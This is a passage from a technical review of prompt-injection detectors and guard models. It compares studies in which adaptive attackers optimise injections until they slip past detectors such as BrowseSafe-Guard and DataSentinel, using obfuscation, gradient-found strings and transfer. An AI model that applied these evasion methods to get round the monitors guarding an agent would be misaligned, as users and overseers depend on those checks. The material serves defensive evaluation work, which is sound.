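The calculation can also be too low or too high. Feedback raised the attack's success rate against Kimi K2 to three times the calculated figure. Against Sonnet 5, the first attempt succeeded on 2.05% of tasks, the same rate as in the earlier example, but 64 attempts succeeded on only 30.66%, far below the calculated 73%. Success was concentrated in certain tasks. The attack succeeded on 314 tasks against Sonnet 5, and on 284 of them it also succeeded against all six other agents, although it had optimised the injection for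 each agent separately. On the remaining tasks, further attempts against Sonnet 5 were much less productive than they would be if attempts were independent.

Getting the agent to change its answer was easier than getting it to change something in the sandbox, such as a file or a setting. Against GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded on 81.43% of the goals that concerned only the answer and 28.52% of those that required a change in the sandbox.

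### The same attack against BrowseSafe-Guard

Chen and colleagues then repeated the attack on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with BrowseSafe-Guard in front of it, using the same 1,024 tasks and search procedure. The detector checked each page in Markdown before the agent could read it. If it flagged the page, the agent received a notice that the page was blocked, then continued with its task.

| | No detector | With BrowseSafe-Guard |
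|---|---:|---:|
| ASR, original injection | 4.00% | 1.37% |
| ASR within 8 attempts | 78.91% | 60.35% |
| ASR within 64 attempts | 93.55% | 84.18% |
| ASR within 64 attempts, goals that change the sandbox | 82.13% | 66.67% |
| Mean attempts, counting each failure as 64 | 9.73 | 16.98 |
| Harmless tasks completed | 97.85% | 91.21% |

The detector blocked 94.53% of the pages with their original injections, but the attacker reached its goal on 84.18% of tasks within 64 attempts. In 848 of the 862 successes, the detector let the page through. About 56 of the original pages had passed, so on at least 792 tasks the attacker changed a blocked injection into one that passed and worked. The other 14 attacks succeeded even though the detector blocked the page. Some of these aimed to disrupt the user's task, which blocking the page can do on its own.

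BrowseSafe-Guard prevented about one in ten of the successes the attacker would otherwise have had, and a larger share among goals that change the sandbox. It also made the attacker work longer. But by 64 attempts it had lost about half of the advantage it had at eight. It also reduced the share of harmless tasks completed by 6.64 percentage points, not much less than the 9.37-point fall in ASR.

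The user might not notice a successful attack. In 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed the sandbox, the agent also completed the user's task.

It isn't entirely clear how much the attacker could learn about the detector. Chen and colleagues list feedback on the agent's actions, its answer and the unmet parts of the goal, but not the detector's score. However, the agent received a notice whenever the detector blocked a page, and the attacker's language model reviewed the agent's behaviour, so the attacker could probably often infer that a block had occurred. If so, the attacker roughly knew the detector's decisions but not its scores, and had less information than the attacker in the study of encoder classifiers.

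An attacker who plants text on a website usually can't watch a stranger's agent react to it. But they could run the same product on their own account, develop an injection there, and publish only the version that works.

The test used Markdown, where BrowseSafe-Guard's static recall is about 93.8%. The detector might do better against the same attack on HTML, where its static recall is about 98.0%. However, it flagged 6.93% of the harmless pages in this experiment, and raising the threshold to flag fewer of them would let more injections through.

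This is direct evidence that an attacker can evade a detector in the 0.8-to-8-billion-parameter range, even one with an F1 above 98% on a large and carefully built static test. The evidence covers only one detector, at the bottom of that range, protecting one agent. An 8-billion-parameter detector that also took the user's request as input might take longer to evade.

### Does an evasion work on another detector?

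An attacker who can't query the real detector might optimise against a different one and hope that the attack transfers. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this between two very different detectors, ProtectAI's text classifier and a probe they built to read the internal activations of Qwen3-4B. The probe reads layer 24 of 36, where their interventions had the most influence on whether the model obeyed an injection.

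On fixed tests, the probe had an AUROC of 0.993 for separating injections from harmless questions that used vocabulary typical of attacks, compared with 0.709 for the text classifier. It also caught every injection disguised in any of five ways. The team then gave an attacker full access to the probe. The attacker used gradients to search for a string of tokens that, when added to an injection, would lower the probe's score while Qwen3-4B still obeyed the injection.

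| Detector | Recall at 5% FPR, plain injections | Recall at 5% FPR, with the optimised string |
|---|---:|---:|
| Probe inside Qwen3-4B | 100% | 47.5% |
| ProtectAI text classifier | 62.5% | 60.0% |

A single string hid more than half of the injections from the probe, although the probe had detected injections in every fixed disguise. The same string barely affected the text classifier. All four percentages are multiples of 2.5, so the test may have contained only 40 injections. If so, the classifier missed just one more injection with the string than without it.

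The result suggests that an evasion can depend heavily on the internals of one detector. Keeping a detector secret, or pairing it with one of a different kind, may therefore offer some protection against an attacker who can optimise only against a substitute. The text classifier was not more robust in general, though, since the attacker had not optimised against it and it missed more than a third of the plain injections.

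Hofer and colleagues found a similar pattern among agents without detectors. They took injections that a gradient attack had optimised for Qwen3-4B and tested them on other models, using cases in which the original attack had worked. The injections built to work across many tasks succeeded 47.5% of the time on Qwen3-4B and 36.0% on the larger Qwen3-32B. They succeeded 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and less than 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

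Attacks that transfer within a model family could matter for small detectors because many of them are built on Qwen models, including BrowseSafe-Guard, both sizes of WebAgentGuard and the detector in RAPIDS. Fine-tuning may have made them different enough to prevent transfer, but neither study tested this.

Both transfer results concern strings that look like random fragments of text. An injection that passes because it reads like an ordinary note may transfer better, since that resemblance doesn't depend on one model's internals. This is worth testing because language-model searches and human attackers tend to produce readable text.

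### Stronger attackers and larger budgets

Robustness results also depend on the attacker model. Hofer and colleagues ran their search with GPT-5 Mini and then with GPT-5 as the attacker, against the same unprotected Qwen3-4B agent. When the attacker could tailor the injection to one known task, the stronger model raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 36.6% to 44.6%. When one injection had to work across many tasks, the ASR rose from 10.7% to 45.2%. This harder problem is closer to that of someone who plants text on a public page without knowing what task an agent reading it will have.

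*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in November 2026. The attacker is sixteen agents in eight teams, which share notes and can look up the best candidates found so far. Each agent has up to 20 tries, for a maximum of 320 in total. In each of 100 scenarios, the attacker tries to make the target use a tool unrelated to the user's request. The action is usually harmless, so the target can't rely on danger as a sign of an attack.

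In the main tests, the team switched off Google's safety classifiers and other external defences, so these results are for the models alone. The table gives the attack success rate.

| Target, no detector | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacks, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 320 tries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 69% | 94% |
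| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |

The weaker attacker failed to break Gemini 4 Argon within 150 tries, as did two other Flash models, so an evaluator who stopped there would have reported perfect resistance. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked itself, it succeeded in 13 of the 100 scenarios with the same budget and in 34 when the budget roughly doubled.

More feedback also helped the attacker, Gemini 3.8 Flash. When it could read the target's written reasoning, its success rate within 150 tries rose from 27% to 39% against another copy of itself and from 0% to 8% against Gemini 4 Argon.

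Attacks succeeded much less often in a smaller test with the external defences switched on. Kurakin and colleagues used GLM-5.3 to attack Gemini 3.6 Flash through Google's commercial service in 80 AgentDojo scenarios, and the attack succeeded in only 6 within 25 tries. The defences may explain part of the difference, but the attacker, the goals and the budget all differed from the main tests, and the team didn't repeat this test with the defences off.

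None of these studies tested the strongest of these attackers on a small detector. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V3.1 wrote the injections against BrowseSafe-Guard, and the success rate was still rising late in the search, from 69.63% after 16 attempts to 84.18% after 64. A newer attacker, or one that had access to the detector's score, would probably succeed more often.

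## Why can obfuscation continue without limit?

Attackers can keep finding injections that pass the classifier, and a common explanation is that there are endless ways to write one. This explanation combines three claims: there are too many possible texts to list, an instruction can be put in another form without changing its meaning, and an injection may need no disguise at all. The number of possible texts matters least of the three.

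### Too many texts to list

A modern language model has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, so there are (10<sup>5</sup>)<sup>50</sup>, or 10<sup>250</sup>, possible texts of 50 tokens. Damianakis and Psounis make this calculation in their October 2026 work on PIAtlas, a taxonomy of how injections are built. A computer that had tried a billion texts per second since the Big Bang would have tried about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> of them, so nobody can list every injection or train a detector on all of them.

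But a detector can cover many texts with one rule instead of listing them. A rule that flags every text opening with one particular five-token phrase covers 10<sup>225</sup> texts of this length. Spam filters are useful despite the same enormous number of possible messages, because they respond to features that many messages share.

The number of possible texts is also an obstacle for attackers, because neither they nor testers can cover them all by trying texts at random. Almost all of these texts are gibberish that would have no effect on the target model. Even in two public competitions, where people wrote injections deliberately, only about 2% of the distinct submissions achieved their objective.

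### Changing the form and keeping the meaning

Obfuscation is a more serious problem because it starts from an instruction that works. An attacker can translate, encode, reword or split that instruction, and the target model may still recover its meaning.

Attackers can combine these changes. With ten transformations to choose from at each step, there are 10,000 sequences of four steps and a million of six. A team that wanted 100 training examples of every four-step sequence would need a million examples. Fewer sequences are useful, since some produce the same text, some undo themselves and some leave text that the target can't read. Even so, a fixed test covers few of the useful ones. PIDS-Bench used three kinds of character-level change, all present in the training data, and only 17 of the 38,675 attacked pages in BrowseSafe++ contain an encoded instruction.

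Attackers use obfuscation much more when they face a defence. Damianakis and Psounis labelled 4,000 attack templates from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant protected by detectors and other defences. They found obfuscation in 69% of them, compared with 5% of 4,663 templates from existing benchmarks. Their definition of obfuscation is broad and includes rewording and translation. The comparison also relies on a single competition and counts all attempts, most of which failed. It is still good evidence that benchmarks contain too little obfuscation to represent attackers who can observe how a defence responds.

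Obfuscation works when the target model can recover an instruction that the detector can't. The target is usually much larger and has learned more languages, codes and writing styles. It can also work through difficult text by writing out intermediate steps or, in some products, by running code. A detector that scores text in a single pass can't do either. It may also process less text at a time. For example, BrowseSafe-Guard scores a page in windows of 512 tokens, while the agent reads the whole page.

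*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company, could not. Replacing the target with a more capable model can therefore make an unchanged detector easier to evade.

A detector that misses an attack may still have been able to read the text. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied two content-safety guards with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They trained a probe to recognise harmful requests from a guard's internal activations on plain text, then applied it unchanged to the same requests in 19 encoded forms. If the probe found harmful content but the guard answered "safe", the guard had the relevant information and didn't use it.

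With an ordinary significance test, the probe appeared to work on 17 of the 19 forms for one guard and 12 for the other. Controlling for text length reduced these numbers to 6 and 7, and further controls reduced them again. The result held for both guards on only one character-level disguise, where they passed 8 and 7 of 100 harmful requests whose content the probe could detect. On true ciphers, neither guard blocked more than 2 requests in 100, but the probe was not sensitive enough to show whether the guards had decoded anything.

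Further training on verdicts can help a guard that represents the obfuscated content but passes it anyway. If the guard can't recover the content, it needs either more capability or a separate decoding step.

### Fifteen guards on altered requests

Oblakov and colleagues compared HiveTraceGuard-Pro with 14 other guards, with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, on original and altered versions of Russian requests. The eight alterations include changes to letters and capitalisation, transliteration and informal rewording. Most of the requests concern harmful content rather than prompt injection, so the results are only indirect evidence about injection detectors.

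| Guard | Parameters | Harmful missed, clean | Harmful missed, altered | Harmless flagged, clean | Harmless flagged, altered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PolyGuard-Qwen-Smol | 0.5 billion | 22% | 41% | 4% | 8% |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 0.6 billion | 5% | 13% | 2% | 13% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason | 0.6 billion | 12% | 31% | 3% | 5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 0.6 billion | 14% | 21% | 7% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 billion | 32% | 27% | 9% | 13% |
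| SingGuard | 2 billion | 12% | 24% | 1% | 4% |
| Shieldstral 1.0 | 3 billion | 13% | 24% | 4% | 8% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 4 billion | 9% | 18% | 4% | 4% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | 4 billion | 10% | 16% | 9% | 11% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason | 8 billion | 10% | 21% | 3% | 3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 8 billion | 8% | 15% | 3% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron Safety Guard | 8 billion | 26% | 39% | 4% | 7% |
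| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 43% | 38% | 2% | 8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 38% | 16% | 7% | 24% |
| OpenGuardrails | 15 billion | 32% | 40% | 1% | 3% |

The median guard missed 13% of the unaltered harmful requests and 24% of the altered ones. Twelve of the fifteen guards missed more after alteration. The other three, all Llama Guards, missed fewer but flagged more harmless requests, which is consistent with their reacting partly to odd-looking text.

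F1 would have hidden some of this decline. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, F1 rose from 0.80 on clean requests to 0.89 on altered ones, although both error rates got worse. It rose because 43% of the altered requests are harmful, compared with about 8% of the clean ones.

The two sets also contain different harmless requests, which exaggerates the rise in false alarms. In a separate run on only the harmless requests that the team altered, HiveTraceGuard-Pro flagged 5.3% before alteration and 13.9% after. The comparison of misses is fairer because every altered harmful request comes from the clean set.

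Larger guards weren't consistently more robust to altered requests. The 0.6-billion-parameter YuFeng guard was almost as good as the 8-billion one on clean requests, but its miss rate rose by 19 percentage points on altered ones, compared with 11 for the larger guard. This fits the idea of an ability gap. In the Qwen3Guard family, though, the miss rate rose by about the same amount at both sizes.

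Training on altered text probably mattered more than model size. HiveTraceGuard-Pro was among the smallest guards but missed the fewest altered requests, and its training data included five of the eight alterations. It did worst on informal rewording, which was not in its training data, and missed 30.7% of those requests.

A classifier trained on one alteration may still miss a close variant of it. An earlier version of HiveTraceGuard-Pro was trained on a letter substitution that differed from the test's by a handful of characters, and it missed 67.5% of harmful requests written with the test's substitution. After the team made the two substitutions match and rebalanced the training data, the miss rate was 12.5%. The two versions also differed in other ways, so fixing the mismatch may not explain the whole improvement.

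Across six rounds of adding examples and one change in the training method, recall on altered harmful requests and false alarms on altered harmless ones repeatedly rose or fell together. All of these experiments used a 0.6-billion-parameter model, so they don't show whether a larger one would avoid this trade-off. None of the guards was tested against an attacker who adapted to it.

### Decode everything, or flag everything encoded?

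A developer could instead decode each input before passing it to the detector, or flag anything that looks encoded. Wang (2026) notes in *AttackEval* that decoding takes a lot of computation and is prone to error, while flagging all heavily encoded text causes many false alarms.

Ordinary web pages and tool outputs contain encoded data, such as small images and tracking information. If 5% of a service's harmless inputs contained such data (an invented figure), a rule that flagged every input with encoded data would have a false-positive rate of at least 5%, far above the roughly 1% that users tolerate. The rule would also miss translated and reworded instructions, which aren't encoded.

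*Blind, Not Weak* measured the overhead of decoding jailbreaks sent to models that accept images and text. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 100 harmful requests into eleven forms, five as text and six as images. Before the guard checked a request, the target model transcribed any image and restated the request in plain words.

Guards that read only text blocked none of the requests shown as images. When given a transcript, they blocked 67% to 90%, but the increase in blocked harmless requests varied greatly. Llama Guard 3 blocked 70 percentage points more of the attacks and 9 points more of the harmless requests, while Qwen3Guard blocked 80 points more of the attacks and 70 points more of the harmless requests.

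Decoding made some forms easier to catch, but its overall benefit was much smaller once the attacker could choose among all eleven. On the main target, at least one form worked for 89% of the harmful requests with no guard, 66% with the best guard, and 68% with the best combination of guard and decoding. On the second target, decoding lowered the figure from 82% to 70%.

Decoding can also destroy evidence. On average, the transcripts kept about 80% of the important words of the original requests, but the decoded versions kept only 40%. When the guards checked the text both before and after decoding, the attacker's success rate fell to between 43% and 69%. However, with the better-calibrated guards, 83% to 91% of harmless requests were then refused. These requests were deliberately difficult, and the main target refused about 26% of them without any guard, so a smaller share of ordinary requests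 would be refused.

This method also runs the large target model one or two extra times on each input, which loses much of the saving that makes a small detector attractive.

### Injections with nothing odd about them

An ordinary sentence can be an injection. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested this with three encoder classifiers: ProtectAI's detector and the two sizes of PromptGuard 2. Some of the test instructions had harmful wording, and others had harmless wording but would change what the assistant did, for example by making it answer in another language. Biswas gave the detectors each instruction alone and inside a fixed set of documents, then averaged the scores.

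| Detector | Harmless wording, alone | Harmless wording, in a document | Harmful wording, alone | Harmful wording, in a document |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ProtectAI | 0.523 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.086 |
| PromptGuard 2, 86 million parameters | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| PromptGuard 2, 22 million parameters | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.012 |

A detector that recognises indirect injections should score an instruction higher inside a document than on its own. Only one of the six scores rose, from 0.001 to 0.005. A harmlessly worded instruction in a document scored close to zero (0.070, 0.005 and 0.003).

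These averages don't measure how many injections the detectors missed. Biswas set each detector's threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate on ordinary prompts. The thresholds were 0.028, 0.004 and 0.021, and two of the three averages are above their thresholds. In a separate test with 150 injections of this kind, placed in emails and tables, ProtectAI's detector and the larger PromptGuard 2 each missed 69%, and the smaller PromptGuard 2 missed 97%. ProtectAI's detector also flagged 40% of the harmless documents but only 31% of the injections.

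Biswas concludes that the detectors respond to harmful content rather than to the structure of an injection. This conclusion fits the larger PromptGuard 2, which scored harmful wording higher in both settings. It fits ProtectAI's detector less well, because that detector scored harmless wording more than twice as high as harmful wording when the instruction stood alone.

For ProtectAI's detector, the surrounding text mattered more. Biswas also checked whether added length alone lowered the score. An instruction scored 0.007 inside 600 characters of a coherent, harmless document and 0.600 inside the same length of neutral padding, so the lower score came from the document's content rather than its length.

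When these detectors missed an attack, they gave it, on average, at least a 99% chance of being harmless, which is the result the paper's title refers to. The low thresholds explain most of this, since any text that scores below a threshold of 0.028 has a harmless score above 97%. The finding is still a warning to developers who treat a score near zero as strong evidence of safety.

Biswas ran the indirect injections on two small Qwen models with no other defence, and 41% worked on one model and 43% on the other. The injections that the two larger detectors missed worked about as often as the ones they caught.

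Biswas also prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is inside the 0.8-to-8-billion-parameter range, to act as a detector. At a threshold chosen in the same way, it missed 80.5% of the harmlessly worded injections. But it flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents, and its AUROC was 0.909, compared with 0.625 for the best encoder, so it would have caught more injections at a lower threshold. The larger model evidently used information in these texts that the encoders did not.

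### Judging a text by the user's task

Some injections can't be identified from their text alone, however capable the detector is, because whether a text is an injection depends on the trusted instructions it would override.

A detector that reads only an email must give it the same score regardless of who sent it or what the user asked for, even when the right response depends on both. For example, if an email asks for a summary in rhyme, the assistant should comply if the sender is the user's editor and the user said to follow the editor's instructions, but not if the sender is a stranger and the user asked for a plain summary.

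This puts a limit on accuracy. If a share *q* of the appearances of a given text are injections, a detector that sees only the text can do no better than the more common answer:

lowest possible error rate on that text = min(*q*, 1 − *q*).

If a text is an injection 30% of the time, a detector that always passes it is wrong 30% of the time, and one that always flags it is wrong 70% of the time. A larger model or more training data can't lower the error rate on that text below 30%, but information about the sender and the user's task can.

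WebAgentGuard already takes the user's request as input, but it missed some attacks on fixed tests. The request helps most when it is specific. If a user asks an agent to handle the morning's email, almost any instruction in an email could be part of the job.

### What the impossibility proofs assume

Several theorems show that no filter can be perfect in general. Their assumptions are too narrow to prove that filters fail in practice, though the theorems are often cited as proof of that.

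Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, start from Rice's theorem. It shows that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A text given to a language model can describe a program, so no filter can reliably judge every such text by what the program would do. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem, which assumes unlimited memory, doesn't strictly apply to real systems, where inputs and memory are limited.

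Their other result does cover texts of limited length. It assumes that a model can apply any reversible transformation to its output and that the recipient may know how to reverse it. It also treats a disguised version of a forbidden text as forbidden if the recipient can read it. For any permitted text *a* and forbidden text *b*, some reversible transformation turns *b* into *a*, so *a* might be *b* in disguise and the filter must forbid it. The filter can therefore be consistent only if it permits everything or forbids everything.

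This proof concerns outputs, and Glukhov and colleagues say they have no equivalent for inputs. A person receiving an output might know any secret code, but the target model has to read an injection and can undo only some transformations, so an injection detector needs to consider only those.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) gives a general condition for when a perfect guard can exist, which also applies to guards on outputs. If a model can produce any finite text, a guard that makes no mistakes exists if and only if some algorithm can decide whether any given text breaks the policy. If no such algorithm exists, every guard is wrong about infinitely many texts. This doesn't determine how often a guard errs in practice, because the texts it gets wrong might almost never occur. If text length is limited, a perfect guard exists in principle, since a finite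 table could hold the right answer for every text, but for 50 tokens the table would need 10<sup>250</sup> rows.

The theorem closest to the situation of a small detector is about computing time. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some language models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can separate harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a fixed amount of work to solve. The standard puzzle is to calculate

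*r*<sup>2<sup>*t*</sup></sup> mod *n*, where *n* = *p* × *q*,

that is, the remainder after dividing by the product of two secret prime numbers. Someone who knows only *n* has to square *r* and take the remainder *t* times in a row. Someone who knows *p* and *q* can first replace the exponent with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1).

With *p* = 7, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, the solver squares ten times and gets 16. The creator calculates 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024, takes the remainder after division by 60, which is 4, and gets 2<sup>4</sup> = 16. In a real puzzle the primes are enormous and *t* can be in the billions, so the shortcut saves a lot of work.

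In the proof, a prompt contains a puzzle and a harmful instruction encrypted with the puzzle's solution. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction. The filter does not, and without the solution it can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

The theorem depends on time-lock puzzles, whose existence cryptographers widely assume but have not proved. It also requires the filter to be much faster than the model and to have no access to the model's internals. Many small detectors meet both conditions, but a detector that uses as much compute as the target, or reads the target's activations, does not.

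The theorem differs from practice most in its language model, which Ball and colleagues construct to look for hidden puzzles and solve them. They acknowledge that this behaviour may be contrived. The theorem shows that such a model exists, but not that a particular email assistant would behave this way. Still, according to Zhang, Feng and colleagues, a later team used the underlying idea to defeat four production systems and fourteen open-weight guards.

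### Do attacks follow patterns?

An obfuscated injection fails if the target model can't decode it, so each added layer of obfuscation can make the attack less likely to work. If the target undoes each transformation correctly 80% of the time (an invented figure), it recovers an instruction transformed four times in 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or 41%, of cases. This limit depends on the target's ability, so it loosens as models improve, and it doesn't restrict an injection written in plain language.

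Damianakis and Psounis give a different reason for optimism. They argue that effective injections follow a fairly small number of recurring strategies rather than being arbitrary strings. Examples include claiming authority, imitating a trusted format and inventing a fictional situation. Their taxonomy, PIAtlas, sorts these strategies into six classes and 34 techniques. They compared it with 44 earlier taxonomies and found that none of the 1,488 categories in them required a seventh class. In the benchmark templates they labelled, 77% of attacks used only one or two classes.

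If this is right, a detector could learn the strategies and ignore the endless variations in wording. Damianakis and Psounis tested part of the idea. They used a language model to convert the 4,663 benchmark templates into numerical representations, then grouped similar ones without using the labels. When they instructed the model to represent how an attack was built, the groups' agreement with the PIAtlas labels was 0.51, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the strategies are partly visible in the text. Without the instruction, agreement was 0.36.

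In the same test, two templates from a single benchmark that used the same techniques landed in the same group 98% of the time. When the two came from different benchmarks, this happened only 0.3% of the time, compared with 15% for pairs chosen at random. The groups still depended heavily on each benchmark's wording. A detector that relies on similar representations could learn a technique from one collection and fail to recognise it in another, which would fit the drop in scores that Fomin found when a whole dataset was left out of training.

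The test also contained no harmless texts, so it can't show that the patterns separate attacks from ordinary writing. The most common class appears in 99% of the benchmark templates. It covers direct instructions, including plain commands, which are also common in recipes, manuals and emails between colleagues.

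## Has any detector held up against adaptive attack?

Four teams have attacked their own detectors (DataSentinel, PIShield, PromptArmor and PromptShield) with injections tailored to each one, and most of the attacks failed. DataSentinel is the only one that outsiders are known to have beaten with a strong adaptive attack. The other three are unbroken in published tests, but nobody appears to have attacked them as hard as Nasr and colleagues attacked PromptGuard 2 and the other filter models.

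### DataSentinel's hidden key

DataSentinel uses a language model's weakness for injections as a tripwire. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, instruct a detection model to repeat a secret key, a random string of seven characters, and to ignore the text that follows. They then append the text they want to check. If the answer contains the key, the text passes. If the key is missing, the text has probably hijacked the model:

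flag *x* if the key does not appear in the detection model's answer to (instruction + *x*).

If an email asks for a summary in rhyme, the detection model might output a rhyme instead of the key, and the system would flag the email.

The idea, called known-answer detection, is older than DataSentinel. An earlier detector that used an ordinary language model wrongly flagged up to 10% of clean texts and missed up to 21% of the injections from one optimised attack. For DataSentinel, Liu and colleagues improved the method by fine-tuning Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to be easier to hijack.

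The check works poorly when it relies on a model that resists injections. With two models hardened against injection, it missed 99% and 95% of optimised attacks. However, the same hardened models also served as the target, and only 5% and 4% of the missed injections achieved the attacker's goal.

### Training against an attacker

Liu and colleagues trained the detection model against a simulated attacker. Let *L*<sub>key</sub>(*x*) be minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the detection model writes the key after reading *x*. It is 0.11 if that probability is 90% and 4.6 if it is 1%. Let *L*<sub>goal</sub>(*x*) be the same quantity for the target model and the output the attacker wants. The attacker needs both to be low:

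attacker: choose *x* to minimise *L*<sub>key</sub>(*x*) + α · *L*<sub>goal</sub>(*x*).

Training pushes the detection model the other way on attacked texts, while teaching it to keep repeating the key on clean ones:

detector: minimise β · (average *L*<sub>key</sub> on clean texts) − (average *L*<sub>key</sub> on attacked texts).

Liu and colleagues set the weights α and β to 1. This is a minimax problem, in which the detector minimises its loss against an attacker trying to maximise it. Nobody can solve it exactly for a language model, so they alternated between optimising the detector and the attacker for three rounds.

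In each round, the simulated attacker took ten optimisation steps to adjust a short string of tokens between the harmless text and the injected instruction. It used the same string for every text because optimising a separate one for each would have taken far more computation. The detection model then trained for 500 steps against that string. All the training examples came from one dataset of short summarisation tasks, and the whole process took about three hours on one graphics processor.

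Liu and colleagues tested the detector against static attacks, using 35,700 attacked texts made from nine published attacks and seven kinds of language task, such as spam detection and grammar correction. The miss rate (100% minus recall) was at most 7% for any attack and combination of tasks, and the false-positive rate (FPR) was at most 1%. A version built on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model missed about 1% of injections.

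The team's adaptive test was also more demanding than most. The attacker had full access to the detection model and the target model, and knew everything about the check except the key. It optimised each text for 50 steps, testing it against a new random key at each step. The attacker always tried to make the target model label a text as positive or negative (sentiment analysis).

| Detection method | Missed, six other protected tasks | Missed, protected task also sentiment analysis |
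|---|---:|---:|
| Known-answer detection, no fine-tuning | 18–53% | 93% |
| Fine-tuned without a simulated attacker | 16–43% | 96% |
| DataSentinel | 0–6% | 87% |

Training against an attacker clearly helped with this attack. Injections that had stopped working can't explain the low miss rates, since the target model still scored 75% to 88% on the attacker's task when the two tasks differed.

The 87% miss rate shows a limit of the method, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. If the user wants a sentiment label and the attacker wants a different one, altering the data can be enough, and a detector that looks for injected instructions then has nothing to find.

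Adversarial training did not work equally well for every design. The team also trained Mistral-7B as an ordinary classifier against a simulated attacker. That classifier flagged between 30% and 72% of clean texts, depending on the task, and missed between 13% and 57% of the injections from one optimised attack. This suggests that the hidden key contributed a lot to DataSentinel's scores, although the classifier was trained on a single summarisation dataset, which may have had too little variety.

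### How outsiders defeated DataSentinel

Nasr and colleagues attacked DataSentinel with an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning. They used two tasks from the original evaluation, sentiment analysis and spam detection. The target model had instructions to do one, and the attacker had to add a passage to the data that made the target model do the other without triggering the detector.

The attack bypassed DataSentinel in every case. The target model performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy for both tasks, about as well as with no defence. This accuracy measures performance on the attacker's task, so it isn't directly comparable with an attack success rate (ASR) that counts the scenarios in which an attack succeeds.

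The two studies reached opposite results even though they share a pair of tasks. In that pair, spam detection is the protected task and sentiment analysis is the attacker's, and Liu and colleagues' own optimised attack evaded the detector only 1% of the time. Nasr and colleagues tested only two tasks, both simple text classification, but their result is enough to refute a general claim that DataSentinel detects adaptive attacks. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) also reports defeating this kind of hidden-key check.

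DataSentinel also did poorly on unfamiliar static tests. In *PromptArmor*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran it on AgentDojo, where it missed 48.78% of injections and reduced the attack success rate only from 54.53% to 38.63%. In *PIShield*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that it flagged every clean text in two collections of long documents. Both papers share authors with the DataSentinel paper, so the teams had little reason to make it look bad, although each was presenting a newer detector.

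He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, retested seven defences, including DataSentinel, on AgentDojo. They averaged the success rates of the most successful attack on each defence. With an agent built on Qwen3-4B, the average was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for six adaptive ones. Part of this increase may come from the choice of cases, because the team ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive attacks on only 40, which they had selected as vulnerable. The average also covers several kinds of defence, so it is weak evidence about DataSentinel in particular.

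### Why training against one attacker did not cover others

Adversarial training lowers the detector's loss on attacks that the simulated attacker can find:

training: minimise over detectors [ the worst loss over attacks in *A* ],

where *A* is the set of attacks within the simulated attacker's reach. A real attacker can choose from a larger set, and nothing in the training limits the loss outside *A*.

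For DataSentinel, *A* was small. The simulated attacker could change only one string, in one position, in a few steps, and the result was gibberish. Nasr and colleagues' attacker wrote readable passages that redefined the task instead of openly replacing it. The detector generalised to some attacks outside *A*, including the 50-step attack, which could change the whole text. But that attack used the same gradient method as the training, so it may have closely resembled the attacks in *A*.

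Image classifiers have a similar history. Nasr and colleagues note that training them on a fixed collection of attacks failed, and that meaningful robustness came only from optimising new attacks during training. Even then, the robustness covered only the space of attacks used in the optimisation. DataSentinel did optimise its attacks during training, so it avoided the basic mistake of relying on a fixed collection. But researchers can define the space of image attacks by limiting how far each pixel may change, and no comparable limit covers every way of wording an instruction.

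More training examples don't necessarily make *A* larger. He et al. point out that an attacker model rewarded only for success tends to repeat whichever approach worked first. If 9,900 of 10,000 generated attacks use one approach (invented numbers), the detector trains on only 100 examples of everything else.

He and colleagues therefore also rewarded their simulated attacker for approaches that earlier attacks had not used. They trained an agent this way to reason about whether each action serves the user's task. Each of the six adaptive attacks succeeded against it less than 10% of the time, averaging 2.92% on one model and 3.75% on another. This is promising, but the team ran the test themselves, and the agent resists injections without a separate detector.

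### PIShield reads the model's activations

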